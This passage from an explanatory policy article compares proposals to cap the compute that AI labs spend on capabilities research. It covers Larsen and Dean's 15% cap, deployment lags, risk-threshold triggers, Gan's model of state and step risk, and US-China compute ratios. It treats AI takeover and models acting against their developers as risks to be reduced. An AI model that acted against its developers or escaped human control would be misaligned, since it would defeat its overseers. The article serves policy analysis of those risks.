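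Customers would get about two and a half times as much compute as before, so this plan doesn't reduce the service they receive today, but they would wait longer for better models. The company also needs customers who will pay for so much more inference. Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, which is encouraging. But Gan cites Anthropic's warning, in the same securities filing, that its leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change. For example, a data centre designed for large training runs may not work well for answering millions of short questions.

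### The estimated delay of one year

Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Candidates include the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, which relies on international coordination, and Plan S, an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

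The length of the delay depends heavily on how fast total compute grows. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, the company that cut capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% will be using as many chips for it as before after about ten and a half months:

log(64 ÷ 19) ÷ log(4) = 0.88 years

The cap still has an effect after that, because an uncapped lab would have kept growing too. The capped lab always has the capabilities compute that the uncapped lab had ten and a half months earlier. It can therefore repeat the uncapped lab's research ten and a half months later, and the actual delay will be shorter because the capped lab doesn't start from zero.

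The same reasoning gives a maximum delay for any constant share:

| Yearly growth in total compute | Maximum delay from a cut to 19% | Maximum delay from a cut to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 21 months | 25 months |
| × 3 | 13 months | 16 months |
| × 4 | 10.5 months | 12.6 months |

Gan (2026) applies this relationship in reverse in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. When compute quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late can reproduce the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

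The maximum delay applies only to distant milestones. If compute quadruples each year and the exponent is 0.45, a milestone that an uncapped lab would reach in 18 months would take about eight and a half months longer under a 15% cap. If agents had replaced the staff, so that the cap reduced labour as much as experiments, the exponent would be closer to 1 and the delay would be about 11.7 months. A delay of a year is therefore at the optimistic end for growth this fast, though quite plausible if growth slows.

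The estimate also assumes that labs comply from January, less than two months after Larsen and Dean published the proposal. An audit error of 6% of all compute would let a lab at the cap do 40% more capabilities research than the rule allowed.

Another weakness of a cap expressed as a share of all compute is that a lab can raise its allowance by buying chips. If a company with 100 units of compute adds another 100 to serve customers, its 15% allowance grows from 15 units to 30. The proposal would even help fund the purchase, because it moves chips to customers who bring in revenue. Regulators could instead limit the absolute amount of capabilities compute, but if total compute grew fourfold in a year, holding that amount at its first-day level would mean cutting its share from 19% to under 5%. They would also have to decide whether a small lab gets the same allowance as a large one.

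### Why limits on training runs are not enough

Restricting only large training runs would be simpler, since a lab can hardly hide one from an auditor with good access. Lifland argues that this would be much less effective than slowing the software research behind them, because a software overhang builds up while a lab can't train.

Suppose new algorithms halve the compute needed for a given model every six months, and a government stops all large training runs for a year. The first run afterwards would achieve what would have taken four times as many chips before the pause. Society would have gained a year, but would then face a bigger jump in capability than it had ever handled. Lifland also worries that China could steal the unused algorithms, or that the algorithms could spread to other developers. Competitors might then benefit from a pause that left research alone, without having to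 slow down themselves.

A cap on all capabilities R&D reduces this build-up, but it doesn't prevent large training runs. A lab with a million H100-equivalents would have 150,000 available under a 15% cap, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in less than three weeks. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that. The cap would mainly force the lab to run fewer experiments before each training run.

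A deployment lag is an alternative that doesn't limit compute. Under a nine-month lag, for example, researchers could use only models that finished training at least nine months ago. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use of new models to reallocating compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long term.

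A constant cap slows research most when the danger is lowest. In Gan's model, halving the share for capabilities research cuts the pace by 29% at the start but by only 10% at the end, because the slowed lab gets there later, when it has more chips. AI Futures Project raised this objection to its own earlier proposal for fixed shares. It would rather gain time late in the process, when going too fast is riskier and AI can contribute more to safety research. A lag is better timed because old models hold research back more when new ones are improving quickly.

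### Limits that begin at a risk threshold

Larsen and Dean's cap would apply whether or not the danger proved real. IFP proposes giving companies incentives to shift compute and staff out of dangerous activities only after automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Some of those resources would go to customers and new applications, and some to research that makes models safer or helps society withstand their effects.

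IFP doesn't think the automation of research justifies such a shift today. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to prepare guidelines in advance, with input from labs and chip companies. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the required human oversight, how to divide resources between capabilities and safety, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies. IFP compares this to planning for the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities.

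The case for waiting is that an unnecessary cap would delay the benefits of more capable AI, which might find cures for diseases or speed up economic growth. IFP points out that even a lab under a pacing limit could improve its models much faster than labs do now, as long as a leap like the one with Claude Mythos did not happen every day. It also fears that a government without a plan would respond to public anger with something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

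But a conditional rule needs a measurement to trigger it, and the evidence so far has been ambiguous. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. Only a threshold based on Anthropic's tests would have started a reallocation. METR could say only that Anthropic's July models had "plausibly" crossed an early-warning line. If a lab and its regulator spend three months arguing about a result like that, research continues at full speed in the meantime.

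Lifland also observes that under conditional limits, one company might slow down while another doesn't, or the same company might slow down one week and speed up the next. That is sensible if the danger really differs, but it gives each lab a strong reason to dispute its own test results, especially when a competitor has just passed.

A government could reduce the harm from a late warning by starting with a loose cap that applies to everyone and tightening it at a threshold. Companies would already have the logs and auditors, and a regulator would not have to design the rule during an emergency.

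### Gan's model of who should pay for safety

Any increase in safety research has to take compute from something else. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. The paper models one lab from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

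At full speed the lab puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. It covers the distance in 18 months, with a 75% probability of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its total compute doubles every six months. The pace at which capability grows is:

pace = productivity of the current model × (capabilities share × total compute)^0.5

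The exponent is slightly higher than Greenblatt's 0.45. By the end of the period, a given amount of compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start, because a better model helps with the work. If the lab halves its capabilities share, its pace immediately falls to 71% of what it would have been, and it finishes about four months late.

Gan divides the danger into state risk and step risk. State risk accumulates each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from creating a more capable model, and depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. A lab that spends four months instead of two on the same improvement doubles the state risk from that stage but leaves the step risk unchanged.

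Slowing down is therefore useful only if the lab learns something in the extra time. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk:

risk per month = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−knowledge)

With 5% of compute going to safety, the lab learns enough to halve the risk about every eight months, compared with what it would otherwise be at that capability and pace. Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute (the lab learns from watching its deployed models, for instance) and that extra compute has diminishing returns for the other half.

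**Customers or capabilities research.** If the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capabilities research, new models arrive later, which also gives safety researchers more time before each one but leaves people living longer with the risks of the current model. Gan finds that, on balance, a unit of safety compute taken from capabilities research reduces risk 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

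It can also cost customers more. Gan assumes that capabilities research ends when the lab reaches the final milestone, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use all of that, each month of delay keeps a large increase in service from them. Gan measures what each source achieves for the same loss of service:

| Customers' share of compute at the end | Risk removed if capabilities research pays | Risk removed if customers pay |
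|---|---|---|
| 95%, because they can use all the freed compute | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| 45%, because they can use none of it | 0.111 | 0.084 |

It is better to take compute from customers in the first case and from capabilities research in the second. The two sources are equally good when customers are left with 63.5% of the compute. If customers would be left with less than that, some of the compute should come from capabilities research.

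Gan's threshold depends on the starting split and on how much service the regulator will give up. The main comparisons allow customers to lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. That loss is enough to raise safety's share from 5% to almost 15% at a constant rate, while customers' share drops from 45% to about 35%. If the regulator allows a loss three times as large, capabilities research becomes the less harmful source of compute for safety, however much compute customers can use later, because customers would have so little left that each further cut would hurt them badly.

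Capabilities research is also the cheaper source if its original share is above about 64%, the same as in Larsen and Dean's example. Gan thinks Anthropic may be in this position, since its accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending didn't go to serving paying customers. But under Gan's less extreme estimate, that figure could be as low as 62%, and both figures include safety research. The accounts therefore don't show which source would be cheaper for Anthropic.

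With the same limit on lost service, the lab can lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by taking more from customers early and less later. In the rules Gan tested, also cutting capabilities research lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

Both probabilities follow from assumed risks. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which gave its numbers only for illustration. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the same policy reduces it to 14%. In both cases the policy cuts the total accumulated risk roughly in half, a result that depends on how productive Gan assumed safety research to be.

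Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows why this matters for a regulator that promises both to keep the risk below roughly 1% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year. Safety research would have to reduce the final model's risk by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a lab's compute. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises, however the lab divides its compute.

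A regulator who fixes compute shares knows roughly when new models will arrive but not how dangerous they will be. Limiting risk instead controls the danger but makes the timing uncertain, because, as Gan explains, the delay then depends on how successful safety research is. A compute cap is easier to enforce, since counting chips is easier than estimating the probability of disaster. But it could leave people exposed to a very high risk even if every lab complied.

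### Rival developers

If only one lab accepts a cap, a competitor may overtake it, so most of these proposals would apply to every leading American lab. Foreign labs are harder to include. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Gan's 12-month limit on any delay comes from this estimate.

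Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US can slow down without falling behind because its main advantage over China is compute. The US has about nine times as much compute in total, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. That might make the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could give up part of this advantage for safety and still keep pace.

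Whether the American lab keeps its lead in capabilities compute depends on the size of the cap. If both labs began with 64% of their compute in capabilities R&D and only the American one cut its share to the 19% in Larsen and Dean's illustration, it would have 3.5 × 19 ÷ 64, or 1.04 times as much capabilities compute as the Chinese lab. At their proposed cap of 15%, it would have only 0.82 times as much. The American lab would still start with better models, which would help it for a while.

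Parrack also considers that China might combine the compute of several companies while American labs continue to work separately, or that export controls on chips could fail. Either would shrink the ratio of 3.5 and make a strict cap riskier. However, Parrack notes that a lead helps little if a rival can steal the model weights, and slower development would give labs time to improve their security. Accidents have also delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a more careful lab might not end up much slower.

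These arguments suggest that a government worried about China should set the cap according to the compute ratio and raise it if the ratio falls. A fixed 15% cap is hard to justify on those grounds, though a regulator who thought losing control was a much greater risk than losing the lead might still choose it.

### Safety research that improves capabilities

Compute moved into safety research can still speed up AI development if the research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project allowed for this when it modelled its August plan, which reserves 25% of compute for safety and leaves 5% for capabilities R&D. It assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities R&D.

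If a lab cut capabilities R&D from 64% of its compute to 5%, its pace would fall to 32% of the old level under the formula with the exponent of 0.45. With the side effects of safety research included, the pace would fall only to 43%. In Larsen and Dean's example, the same proportion of side effects would raise the pace only from 58% to 61%, because safety research is small there compared with the remaining capabilities research. Side effects weaken the strictest limits most, since these leave a lab with little other capabilities research and a large safety budget.

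Gan similarly finds that a regulator who commits to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless that research also advances capabilities.

Larsen and Dean count all such mixed work as capabilities, so it uses up the cap. The AI Futures Project's plan would instead require labs to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mostly need to check that the lab had published the work, which is easier than judging the work's purpose.

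A lab that has to publish its experiments may refuse to use its best models and production code in them, and safety research on outdated systems is less useful. Publication would also share any accidental advance with everyone, including labs outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute, which would do little harm even if labs used all of it for capabilities. It suggests raising the minimum towards 25% only if the published work turned out to be mainly about safety.
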